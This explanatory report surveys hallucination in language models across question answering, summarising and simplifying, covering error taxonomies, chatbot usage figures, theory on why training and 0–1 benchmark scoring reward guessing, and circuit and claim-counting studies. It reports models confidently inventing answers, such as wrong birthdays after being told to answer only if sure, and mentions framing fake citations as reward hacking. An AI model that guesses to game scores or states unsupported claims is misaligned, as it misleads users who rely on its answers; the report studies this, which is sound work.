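# How reliable language models are at answering questions, summarising and simplifying text

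## The three tasks, their errors and how widely they are used

A large language model is a computer program that responds to text by writing more text, choosing each word according to probabilities it learned from a very large collection of writing. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are chatbots that run on such models. People ask them questions and use them to summarise long documents or put letters full of jargon into plain words. In all three tasks, the output can include something that the facts or the source do not support, and it can leave out something the reader needed. The text reads smoothly even when it contains these errors, and people often use a model because the original is too long or too hard to follow, which leaves them badly placed to notice the mistakes.

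### What goes in and what should come out

In question answering, the model is given a question and should answer it in ordinary sentences. Sometimes it has only the question and answers from memory, meaning from what it learned in training (researchers also call this closed-book answering). In other cases the software first fetches documents, from the web or from a company's own files, and adds them to the model's input with the question, a step called retrieval. People ask a model to answer from memory much as they would consult an encyclopedia. When documents are attached, they more often want the one paragraph in a manual or a policy that settles their case. Retrieval gives the model better material but also makes the job harder in one respect, because the model has to make one answer out of several documents. These may repeat, complement or contradict each other, as Alansari and Luqman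 (2025) note in their survey of the research, *Large Language Models Hallucination*.

A summary should be shorter than the document or documents it covers and keep their most important content. An extractive summary consists of sentences copied from the source. An abstractive summary puts the content into new sentences, which is what a chatbot normally does. Alansari and Luqman consider abstractive summaries more prone to hallucination, because the model can change the meaning when it paraphrases. But a copied sentence can mislead as badly as a false one if the summary leaves out the qualification that followed it. Readers use summaries to decide whether a document is worth reading, or instead of reading it.

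Text simplification aims to put a text that is too difficult for its reader, such as a consent form, a letter from a court or a medical article, into easier words and shorter sentences without changing the content. The result may well be longer than the original, since a good simplification explains terms that the original left unexplained. In practice, simplification overlaps with summarisation. For example, someone who asks for "the main points in plain English" wants both.

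### Names for the errors

Hallucination is fluent model output that is false or unsupported by the source it should be based on. This definition combines two standards. Factuality is agreement with the world, while faithfulness is agreement with the source the model received. Only factuality applies to an answer from memory, since it has no source. For a summary or a simplification, faithfulness comes first. An answer from documents has to meet both standards, which can conflict, because an answer that is faithful to a fetched web page is false if the page is wrong.

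A statement can also be true but unfaithful to its source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example based on a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One model's one-sentence summary correctly placed the election in 2016, but the year was not in the article; the model had supplied it from its training. The same sentence also renamed the candidate "Zac Goldwin". A reader who has only the article cannot tell which additions are correct. Correct and incorrect additions therefore both count as unsupported statements, a term that covers anything in the output that the given source does not back.

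Maynez and colleagues would accept such additions where they are factual and make a better summary. They give the example of sports reports, which gain from a writer's knowledge of the game. A lawyer who needs the gist of a contract will take the stricter view. Maynez and colleagues also found that over 90% of the material their systems had added from outside the article was wrong. Those systems are far weaker than today's chatbots, so the proportion does not carry over, but it does show that the mere possibility of an addition being true is little reason to trust it.

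Researchers further divide unfaithful statements into intrinsic and extrinsic errors. An intrinsic error contradicts the source, usually by garbling its material. Another summary of the Goldsmith article began with "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", although in the article Khan was a candidate and Boris Johnson was the mayor. An extrinsic error adds something that is not in the source, as when a third system called Zac Goldsmith "Nigel Goldsmith".

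Researchers define these labels differently. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) defines "extrinsic" as inconsistent with the training data or with reality. The correct "2016" is not an error under that definition, but Maynez and colleagues count it as an extrinsic hallucination. Cossio also counts an omission as an intrinsic hallucination when the missing detail leaves an inaccurate picture of the source. Anyone comparing two published rates of "extrinsic hallucination" therefore has to check what each author counted.

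Treating omission as a separate category of error is clearer. An omission is source content that the reader needed but the output leaves out. An output can have omissions even if everything in it is true and faithful to the source. Omissions are also harder to identify than contradictions, because a summary has to leave out most of its source, and whether a particular gap matters depends on who is reading and why.

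A model abstains when it declines to answer or says it does not know. Abstaining counts against the model if it could have answered correctly, and in its favour if it could not. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes this in its definition of factuality and truthfulness, under which models should volunteer their uncertainty honestly as well as get facts right.

Researchers disagree about what "hallucination" means and whether to use the word. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched 14 databases and collected 333 definitions, but found no agreed meaning, and some definitions contradicted others. Around 2000, computer vision researchers used the word favourably, for programs that filled in missing pixels. The paper also relays two objections from the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin*: a language model has no senses, so it cannot misperceive anything,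 and using a symptom of mental illness to describe software faults adds to the stigma that patients already bear. Two proposed replacements, "confabulation" and "delusion", have much the same problem. Maleki and colleagues prefer "fabrication", "stochastic parroting" (repeating patterns from the training data without understanding them) and "hasty generalization". None of these has replaced "hallucination", perhaps because each describes only part of what that word covers.

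### One source, three faulty outputs

An invented example shows how the errors look in practice. Here is the source:

> In a 12-week trial of 120 adults over 65, drug X lowered blood pressure by 8 points on average. Nine patients stopped because of dizziness.

Suppose a model summarises it as "Drug X safely lowers blood pressure in adults."

The source does not support the word "safely". It makes no judgement on safety, and its only relevant sentence suggests the opposite, since nine of the 120 patients (7.5%) gave up the drug and dizziness can lead to falls in people over 65. Two careful annotators might still classify the error differently. One might call it extrinsic because the source contains no judgement on safety for the summary to contradict, and the other might call it intrinsic because "safely" seems inconsistent with nine people giving up the drug.

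"In adults" is a subtler error, which could well be called "hasty generalization". The trial enrolled people over 65, but the summary extends the claim to everyone over 18. Both words appear in the source, so comparing vocabulary wouldn't reveal the error. The useful test is entailment, which means that anyone who accepts the source must also accept the claim. This claim fails the test because someone could believe everything in the source about the trial and still doubt that the drug works at 40. Changing "lowered" to "lowers" also stretches the claim, because it presents the average result of one trial as a general property of the drug.

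The summary also omits the size of the effect, the length of the trial, the number of patients and the dizziness. A single sentence doesn't need to include all of that. A doctor would want to know that the drop was 8 points, while someone sifting through hundreds of abstracts for trials of blood pressure drugs might need none of the missing details. A patient who is thinking of taking drug X needs to know about the dizziness more than anything else in the source. A better summary of about the same scope would be: "In a trial in adults over 65, drug X lowered blood pressure on average, but some patients stopped because of dizziness." It still leaves out four numbers, but few readers would need them.

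The omission also helps hide the other error, since "safely" goes unnoticed only because the dizziness is no longer mentioned. A safeguard model, which is a second model that checks the first one's output, can flag "safely" because the word is there, but a missing sentence leaves no text to flag.

Suppose someone gives the model the same source and asks how many patients stopped because of dizziness. The model answers, "Twelve of the 120 patients stopped because of dizziness." This is an intrinsic error. In the source, 12 is the length of the trial in weeks. The answer looks well grounded because a reader who glances back at the source will find a 12 in it.

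If the question were whether the effect lasts for a year, the model should abstain, because the trial ran for 12 weeks and the source does not contain the answer. A plain "yes" would be an extrinsic error, even if a later trial showed that the effect does last that long.

The last example is a faulty simplification: "This medicine will bring your blood pressure down. A few older people felt a little dizzy." The words "will" and "your" turn a group average into a promise to one person, although some patients may have had no fall at all even if the average fall was 8 points. "A little" is not in the source and is unlikely to be true, because these patients stopped taking the drug. The simplification also omits the fact that they stopped. It would still score well on a measure of readability alone, because its sentences are easy to read. A good simplification of the same source might add a sentence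 explaining what blood pressure is. Readers would welcome that addition, although it would also count as an unsupported statement under a strict reading of the definition.

### How many people rely on models for this

In February 2026, 49% of American adults used AI chatbots and a quarter used them daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a nationally representative survey of 5,119 adults. In 2024, a third said they used chatbots, in response to a slightly different question. Surveys like these rely on people's memory and mostly measure whether they ever use chatbots.

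AI laboratories can count messages instead. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by economists at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. A language model sorted one message from each by topic, so that no person read them. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the count to September 2026. It covers plans that individuals manage themselves and leaves out enterprise accounts and the company's coding agent. Two trade journalists have reported on the October 2026 release, Rijo (2026) in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* and Southern (2026) in *ChatGPT Data*.

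| Share | What it is a share of | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | US adults: ever use a chatbot to search for information | February 2026 | Pew Research Center |
| 38% | Employed US adults: ever use a chatbot for tasks at work | February 2026 | Pew Research Center |
| 20% | US adults: ever use a chatbot to get medical advice | February 2026 | Pew Research Center |
| 60% | US adults: ever read AI summaries at the top of search results | February 2026 | Pew Research Center |
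| 28.1% | Consumer ChatGPT messages: practical guidance, including how-to advice, tutoring and health questions | September 2026 | Rijo |
| 21.4% | Consumer ChatGPT messages: writing, including editing, translating and summarising | September 2026 | Rijo |
| About 20% | Consumer ChatGPT messages: seeking information | October 2026 release | Southern |

More Americans read AI summaries in search results than use chatbots, so many people read a model's answer without having chosen to ask a model. A further 10% told Pew Research Center that they were not sure whether they read such summaries. The summaries combine two of the tasks, since they answer a question by condensing web pages.

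Question answering is clearly the largest of the three tasks among the chatbot messages, and its share is larger than the category "seeking information" suggests. Chatterji and colleagues use that category only for requests for facts that should be the same for everyone, such as the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon. They classify a request for a training plan to meet those times as practical guidance. When they sorted messages by purpose instead of topic, 49% were requests for information or advice.

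They also found that information-seeking grew from 14% to 24% of messages in the year to July 2025. That 24% and the newer "one in five" come from datasets that do not quite match, so the difference between them is not good evidence of a decline. For July 2024, writing accounts for 36% of messages in the study and 34.1% in the later release. ChatGPT's users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, so 24% is more than four billion requests for information. If one reply in a hundred were wrong, there would be over 40 million wrong answers a week. The user base has since grown from 700 million people to more than a billion, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

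The figures for summarisation and simplification are much rougher. In the study by Chatterji and colleagues, about two-thirds of writing requests were for ChatGPT to modify text the user had supplied, which presumably includes simplification as well as editing and translation. The study put summaries in the same category as written arguments. That category was the fourth most common of five kinds of writing, so it made up at most a quarter of writing requests. If the ranking still held in September 2026, summaries and arguments together made up at most about 5% of consumer messages.

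That is probably a poor guide to how many machine-written summaries people read. Summarising is largely office work, and OpenAI acknowledges that its data likely underrepresent business use. Even on consumer plans, writing accounted for 40% of work-related messages in mid-2025, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) lists information retrieval among the fastest-growing tasks at work. Neither the message counts nor the survey covers the summaries that mail and office programs now place above long threads and documents, often without anyone asking for them.

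The drug X example matters in practice because many people ask chatbots about their health. One American adult in five gets medical advice from a chatbot. Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* reports OpenAI's estimate that 40 million people worldwide bring healthcare questions to ChatGPT. Seven in ten of the healthcare conversations take place outside normal clinic hours, when a doctor is seldom available to ask about a symptom such as dizziness.

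## Why models state things they do not know

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 in May 2025 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as Kalai was born in autumn. "I don't know" would have been a correct answer each time.

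The paper, by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, explains such answers through the two stages of training. In pretraining, a base model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant, partly by rewarding good answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining leads models to make false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true, and that post-training doesn't remove them all because the usual tests reward guessing. A revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

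### From judging statements to making them

False training text leads to false output, but the proof excludes this cause by assuming error-free training data. With such data, a model could avoid all errors by always outputting "I don't know" or by reciting its training text word for word. Either would be useless as a model of language, though, and the proof concerns models that fit the language well.

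The plausible texts that a model could produce can be divided into a set V of |V| valid texts and a set E of |E| errors. In what Kalai and colleagues call the Is-It-Valid problem, the task is to label texts as valid or not, when half come from the training data, and are therefore valid, and half are picked at random from E. Any base model can do this without further training, because it assigns a probability to every text. A text is labelled valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, and an error otherwise.

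The error rate in the quiz sets a minimum for the error rate in writing:

> G ≥ 2M − |V|/|E| − δ

G is the generative error rate, the probability that a text the model produces belongs to E. M is the misclassification rate, the share of quiz items the model labels wrongly. The last term, δ, measures calibration at the threshold. It is the difference between the share of the model's outputs that are among the accepted texts and the share of the training data that is.

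The factor of 2 comes from the way the quiz is built. The model writes each error it accepts with a probability above 1/|E|, but that error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the quiz. Now suppose the valid texts that the model rejects make up 30% of the training data, and so 15% of the quiz. Then 30% of the model's output, give or take δ, must also fall at or below the threshold of 1/|E|. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of that output, since each has a probability of no more than 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors.

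For example, a birthday missing from the training data has one valid date and 364 possible errors. A model with no information about the birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects all of them, including the right one. It therefore gets half the quiz wrong, δ is zero, and the bound is 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%. This matches the error rate of picking a date at random, which is wrong 364 times out of 365.

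Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If the training data falls among the accepted texts more often than the model's output does, training can still improve the fit by raising the probability of all those texts by the same factor. In measurements of GPT-4 that OpenAI published in 2023, the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and the post-trained model much less so, which is consistent with this. A model that always outputs "I don't know" where the training text gives dates avoids errors, but it no longer imitates its training data, so its δ is 1 and the bound does not imply any errors.

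### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling has rules, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. For facts like birthdays, which follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

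The proof allows the model to memorise every training fact perfectly, so it does not depend on models forgetting what they have read only once. The errors concern people whose birthdays the model never saw, and the once-seen share estimates how often such people will come up. The method goes back to Alan Turing. Someone who has logged 100 birds, 20 of them the only one of their species in the log, should expect roughly a one in five chance that the next bird will be of a new species. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version, points out that training cannot have depended on the unseen birthdays. They might as well be drawn at random after training has finished, so no classifier can do better than chance on them.

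The full inequality, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, subtracts some corrections from the once-seen share s:

> G ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples and |E| is the number of wrong answers per question, which is 364 for birthdays. With a billion examples, the corrections other than δ lower the 20% bound by about one percentage point, to 18.9%. With only a million, they lower it by over 12 points, so "at least 20%" is approximately right only for very large training sets. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is very close to s, so the bound can't be raised by much.

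The theory is consistent with the fact that models rarely get country capitals wrong, since these appear often in training text. Kalai and colleagues also cite experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely support the link between hallucination, calibration and facts that appear only once in training. *Innovation* (2026) reaches the same qualitative conclusions from weaker assumptions, including in cases where the original 2024 bound falls to zero.

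Language models are notorious for inventing book and article references, even though real publications tend to appear many times, on personal pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suspect the reason is that a neural network stores information less reliably than a database. Errors in counting letters also have little to do with rare facts. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Models receive text in chunks such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which hide the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and counted one D.

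### Why later training leaves errors in place

Post-training removes many of these errors, and hallucination rates have fallen a good deal since the early models. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of what remains to the way developers grade models. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Abstaining therefore never scores better on average than the model's best guess, however doubtful that guess is.

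"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports that nine of ten influential benchmarks give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies on a ten-point scale. An abstention might get 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with factual errors might get 5 or 6.

Ranking models by accuracy alone can favour a model that makes more errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made almost four times as many errors. When the prompt told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

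The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model whose chance of being right is c can expect this score from answering:

> c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile if this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives c(1 − t) > (1 − c)t, and ct cancels, leaving c > t. So the model should answer only when its confidence is above t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives 2 here by mistake.) At 80% confidence, answering earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. At 70% it loses 0.2 points, and at exactly 75% it makes no difference. Ordinary accuracy is the case t = 0, in which any chance of being right justifies a guess.

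Kalai and colleagues added a consistency check to four models to test the effect on rankings. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent.

| Model | Accuracy, no scoring rule stated | Same, with the check | Score when the prompt states a penalty of 1 | Same, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
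| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy but raises every penalised score, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. Most of this reversal comes from the penalty itself, because the check also helped when the graders subtracted a point per error without telling the model. Without the check, telling Grok 4 about the penalty raised its penalised score from 0.02 to 0.22, so the models do adjust to the stakes to some extent, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher.

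The evidence is weakest on whether benchmark scoring changes how models behave. Developers plausibly train towards the scores they publish, but the experiment measures how scoring ranks finished models and doesn't train any under the new rule. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy on SimpleQA, so accuracy can't be the only factor in what it releases. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) also objects that Kalai and colleagues name both a lack of knowledge and a reward for guessing as causes but don't separate the two empirically. It proposes to do so by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but the honest reply differs.

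### Whether hallucination is unavoidable

The bound applies to base models, but people mostly use post-trained ones, which need not be calibrated. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) make a much stronger claim in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, which presents proofs that every language model must hallucinate.

One proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all possible models and all possible questions. Then define the "true" answer to question 1 as something other than what model 1 outputs, the true answer to question 2 as something other than what model 2 outputs, and so on. Every model on the list now gets at least one question wrong. A stronger version has every model fail infinitely often. (Its printed proof contradicts each model only once, but a list that repeats every model endlessly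 repairs it.)

Another proof uses the halting problem, which is that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If a language model were wrong in only finitely many cases, adding a table of the right answers for those cases would produce a program that decides the halting problem, which is impossible. Mohsin and colleagues also argue that a model of finite size cannot store unlimited arbitrary facts.

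These proofs show that no model can answer everything correctly, but they don't rule out a model that never makes a false statement. The diagonal proof counts any mismatch with the defined truth as a hallucination, including "I don't know". The halting proof allows only yes or no as an answer. Kalai and colleagues reply with a counterexample, a system that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and outputs "I don't know" whenever neither applies. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, likewise argues that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because models can abstain. The proofs also don't establish how often errors occur in practice. Suzuki and colleagues, cited in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025), accept that hallucinations are inevitable but argue that they can become statistically negligible.

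The counterexample settles the logical question, but a database with a calculator would be of little use as an assistant. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that eliminating hallucinations unavoidably means losing some useful answers, even when a model is well calibrated. A model that is right 70% of the time on every kind of question, and always reports 70% confidence, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It can get its error rate below 30% only by abstaining from every question. The loss of useful answers therefore depends on how well a model can separate the questions it will get right from the others. The paper recommends plotting how many useful answers a system loses to reach each error rate, because many reported reductions in hallucination come from abstaining more often, without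 any improvement in that ability.

### The choice between answering and abstaining inside the network

Researchers disagree about whether a model can represent facts and detect when one is missing. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation because it assumes this ability. They argue that the architecture cannot detect whether a statement has any grounding in the world, so changing the rewards cannot solve the problem.

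Evidence from inside the networks does not fully support either side. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They used questions with no definite answer, questions about passages that do not contain the answer, multi-step questions with a supporting document removed, and answerable questions for comparison.

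Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible word a score. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score of any word that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score of any word that would begin an abstention. The sign of this difference, positive for answering and negative for abstaining, matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases. When an answerable question was compared with an unanswerable one, the difference was larger for the answerable question about 81% of the time on average, where chance would be 50%. So the models do carry some information about whether they can answer, contrary to what Ackermann and Emanuilov's argument would suggest, but it is imperfect and the models often fail to act on it. Depending on the model, the difference was still positive for between 11% and 41% of unanswerable questions.

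Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network responsible. They attached an adjustable gate to each attention head (which moves information between words) and each feed-forward block (which processes each word's information separately). They trained the gates to widen the gap between answerable and unanswerable questions, while applying pressure first to keep the gates open and then to close them. If a gate closed despite the first pressure or stayed open despite the second, its part must affect that gap. In the median model, such parts made up 5.2% of those tested. Parts that promote answering tend to be in earlier layers. Parts that promote abstaining come later, often too late or with too weak an effect to reverse the result.

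When Nguyen and colleagues moderately amplified the parts that promote abstaining, false answers fell from 29.6% to 19.7% of unanswerable questions, but false abstentions rose from 32.0% to 41.5% of answerable ones. This is the trade-off described above, in which a model makes fewer errors but gives fewer useful answers, and gets no better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Amplifying the other group had roughly the opposite effect. Even amplifying the parts that promote abstaining a thousandfold did not eliminate false answers.

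Removing the parts that promote abstaining made models switch from abstaining to answering more often than the reverse, as expected. But removing the parts that promote answering also made models answer more, with 31.7% of cases switching to answering and 3.4% switching to abstaining. These parts seem to encode much of the distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions, so they do more than promote answering.

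A small classifier that uses the circuit's activity did better than amplification. It raised the share of correct decisions by 12.2 percentage points to 81.4% and cut false abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. False answers fell much less, to about 24.5% as implied by the averages, so most of the gain came from answering questions that the model had needlessly declined.

The study covers only questions that the model should have declined, not wrong answers to answerable questions, such as naming the wrong year for a well-documented battle. The models are small by current standards, although the classifier worked on two larger ones with 27 and 35 billion parameters. The method identifies an abstention by its opening words, so it may miss unusual ways of declining.

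### When memory and source disagree

A model can also give a wrong answer without any sign of doubt because it has learned something false or outdated. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 9,448 items that tests separately for missing knowledge, wrong stored knowledge, faulty reasoning and failure to follow instructions. The items on missing knowledge include recent news, invented entities and private information. Most of the 24 models tested had relatively low error rates on these items, and the models differed much more on wrong stored knowledge and reasoning. Having a model answer only when its confidence is above a threshold does little to prevent errors from wrong stored knowledge, since its confidence may be well above the threshold when it gives the wrong answer.

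Giving a model a document often helps, but what the model learned in training remains in its parameters and also influences each word it writes. Research cited by Nguyen and colleagues has found separate attention heads for information in the supplied text and for learned knowledge, and has traced the recall of facts through the feed-forward blocks. The contributions of all these parts add up to a score for each candidate word. If the document favours one word and the learned knowledge favours another, the model is more likely to output the one with the higher score. The document doesn't automatically get priority in this sum, although training can teach a model to favour it.

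A hospital leaflet might tell frail patients to take no more than 3 grams of paracetamol a day, although most texts about the drug give 4 grams as the adult maximum. If a model's summary of the leaflet says 4 grams, the model has used its memory instead of the source. The number looks right to anyone who knows the usual limit, and a search for "paracetamol maximum dose" would seem to confirm it. A model can also mix memory with the source. Its summary might give the 3 grams correctly but add "every four to six hours", a common instruction that is not in the leaflet. Maynez and colleagues' example, in which a model added a correct year to a news summary, was a mixture of this kind.

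If a document lacks the passage that answers a question, a model may fill the gap from memory, and the reader can't tell which parts came from the document. Kalai and colleagues note that web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because 0–1 grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer. When the document and the model's memory disagree, as with the leaflet, a summary should follow the document. But if someone asks what dose is safe, the model should point out the disagreement by giving both numbers and saying where each comes from.

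## How unsupported and missing content is counted

Suppose a summary of the hospital leaflet makes ten claims and gets only the dose wrong. A grader can record one faulty summary out of one, or one faulty claim out of ten. Most tests of longer outputs count claims, using a procedure that Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, call "Decompose-Then-Verify". It has four steps:

1. Split the output into claims, usually by asking a language model to do it.
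2. Find the evidence for each claim. For a summary or a simplification, this is the source. For an answer from memory, it may be a Wikipedia article that the software has to look up first.
3. Decide whether the evidence entails the claim.
4. Combine the verdicts into a score.

The usual score is claim precision:

> claim precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the output

The score is the share of claims that are supported, and subtracting it from 1 gives the hallucination rate per claim. A mistake at any step changes the score. For example, if the software looks up the wrong article, it counts a true claim as unsupported.

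### How the split changes the score

The source for "Drug X safely lowers blood pressure in adults" was a trial in adults over 65, some of whom stopped because of dizziness. Suppose a grader accepts that the drug lowers blood pressure but rejects "safely" and the extension to all adults. The score then depends on the split:

| Claims | Supported | Claim precision |
|---|---|---|
| "Drug X safely lowers blood pressure in adults" | 0 of 1 | 0% |
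| "Drug X lowers blood pressure"; "The effect holds for adults of all ages"; "Drug X is safe" | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| The same three, plus "Drug X is a drug" and "Drug X affects blood pressure" | 3 of 5 | 60% |

The summary and the grader's opinions are the same in every row. A stricter grader, who doubts that one trial's average shows what the drug does in general, would give 0% in the second row too.

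*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) compared seven ways of splitting the same machine-written biographies into claims. Depending on the method, GPT-4's biographies averaged between 36 and 78 claims, and Wikipedia supported between 35.6% and 56.1% of them. The lowest score came from a method based on a grammatical parser, which turned a mention of civil rights into the claim "Rights are civil". Without that method, the scores ranged only from 51.1% to 56.1%, although the highest average number of claims was still more than double the lowest. So splitting text badly distorts the score more than splitting it finely. The parser-based method also ranked GPT-4 third of 12 models, while every other method ranked it first. Still, a gap of a few points between scores in two papers may come entirely from differences in splitting.

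The splitter can also make mistakes. Wanner and colleagues use the false sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." If the splitter returns only "Charles Babbage was a mathematician", it leaves out both errors, "French" and "food critic", and the sentence scores 100%. If it adds "Charles Babbage was a dancer", that false claim is counted against the model that wrote the sentence, even though the sentence doesn't contain it. Wanner and colleagues recommend checking each claim against the original sentence and discarding any that the sentence does not support. This check removes claims the splitter added, but it doesn't recover those it left out.

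Padding is harder to deal with, because every padded claim is true. Jiang and colleagues point out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. They found that models trained to write obvious or repetitive text easily exceed 80% precision without conveying any substantial knowledge. To fix this, they filter the claims after splitting the text and before checking it. The filter never keeps two claims if one entails the other, and it gives more weight to claims that are less likely to follow from trivial facts such as "this person exists". It should remove both additions from the last row of the table, because saying that a drug lowers blood pressure already implies that it is a drug and that it affects blood pressure.

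It is unclear how consistently people split text into claims. *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (Schmidt, Keim and Dennig, 2025) describes strong disagreement among both human and machine annotators, partly over ambiguous phrases such as "her car" where the text mentions several women. In *VISTA* (2025), annotators' lists of claims overlapped well, with a mean F1 of 0.86 out of 1 (F1 combines how much of each list also appears in the other). But those annotators were editing a list produced by a program, which probably made their answers more similar.

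### HALoGEN's three measures

*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to about 150,000 outputs from 14 models, most of them now several generations old. Its 10,923 prompts cover nine tasks, including summarising 1,278 news articles and simplifying 1,000 passages. For these two tasks, GPT-3.5 splits the output into claims and decides whether the source entails each one. A claim that the source does not support counts as a hallucination even if it is true. In three other tasks the model should decline to answer, for example when a prompt asks about a famous meeting between two people whose lives never overlapped.

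A model that answers only easy prompts can have a low hallucination rate and still be of little use, so HALoGEN has three measures:

> response ratio R = prompts answered ÷ all prompts
>
> hallucination score H = average share of unsupported claims, over the prompts answered
>
> utility score U = average over all prompts of (1 − share of unsupported claims), with 0 for each abstention

For tasks that the model should decline, each abstention scores 1 utility point and each answer scores 0. For the other tasks, the definitions imply that U = R × (1 − H), where U is the utility score, R is the share of prompts answered and H is the hallucination score. When asked for biographies, Llama-2 70B and Llama-3 70B had almost the same hallucination score, 0.34 and 0.35. But Llama-2 answered only 65% of the prompts and Llama-3 answered 98%, so Llama-2's utility score was 0.43 and Llama-3's was 0.64.

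On tasks that call for an answer, a model never gets a higher utility score for abstaining than for guessing. Kalai and colleagues criticise ordinary benchmarks for the same weakness. AA-Omniscience, which tests answers from memory, by contrast subtracts points for wrong answers.

Ravichander and colleagues checked the verifier by labelling 100 claims per task themselves. Its labels matched theirs on 91% of the claims from summaries and 92% of those from simplifications. With a sample this small, the true agreement for summaries could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 95%.

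Even 91% agreement is low for measuring rare errors. The verifier flagged 3% of the claims in GPT-4's summaries. If it was wrong about 9% of all the claims, at most 3 points of that were false alarms, so it missed errors in at least 6% of the claims. The true hallucination rate would then be between 6% and 12%. The paper gives only one agreement figure per task, so agreement may well be higher for GPT-4 than for weaker models, but the gap between a 2% and a 3% hallucination rate on this test is still weak evidence of which model is more faithful.

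### Errors per claim and errors per document

A reader who relies on a whole summary wants to know how likely it is to contain any error at all. If each claim has a probability p of being unsupported, and errors occur independently, the share of documents with at least one error among n claims is:

> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each claim has a 1% chance of containing an error and errors are independent, a 20-claim summary has about an 18% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰). For a 100-claim summary, the chance is 63%. A developer who wants errors in no more than 5% of 20-claim summaries needs an error rate of about 0.26% per claim.

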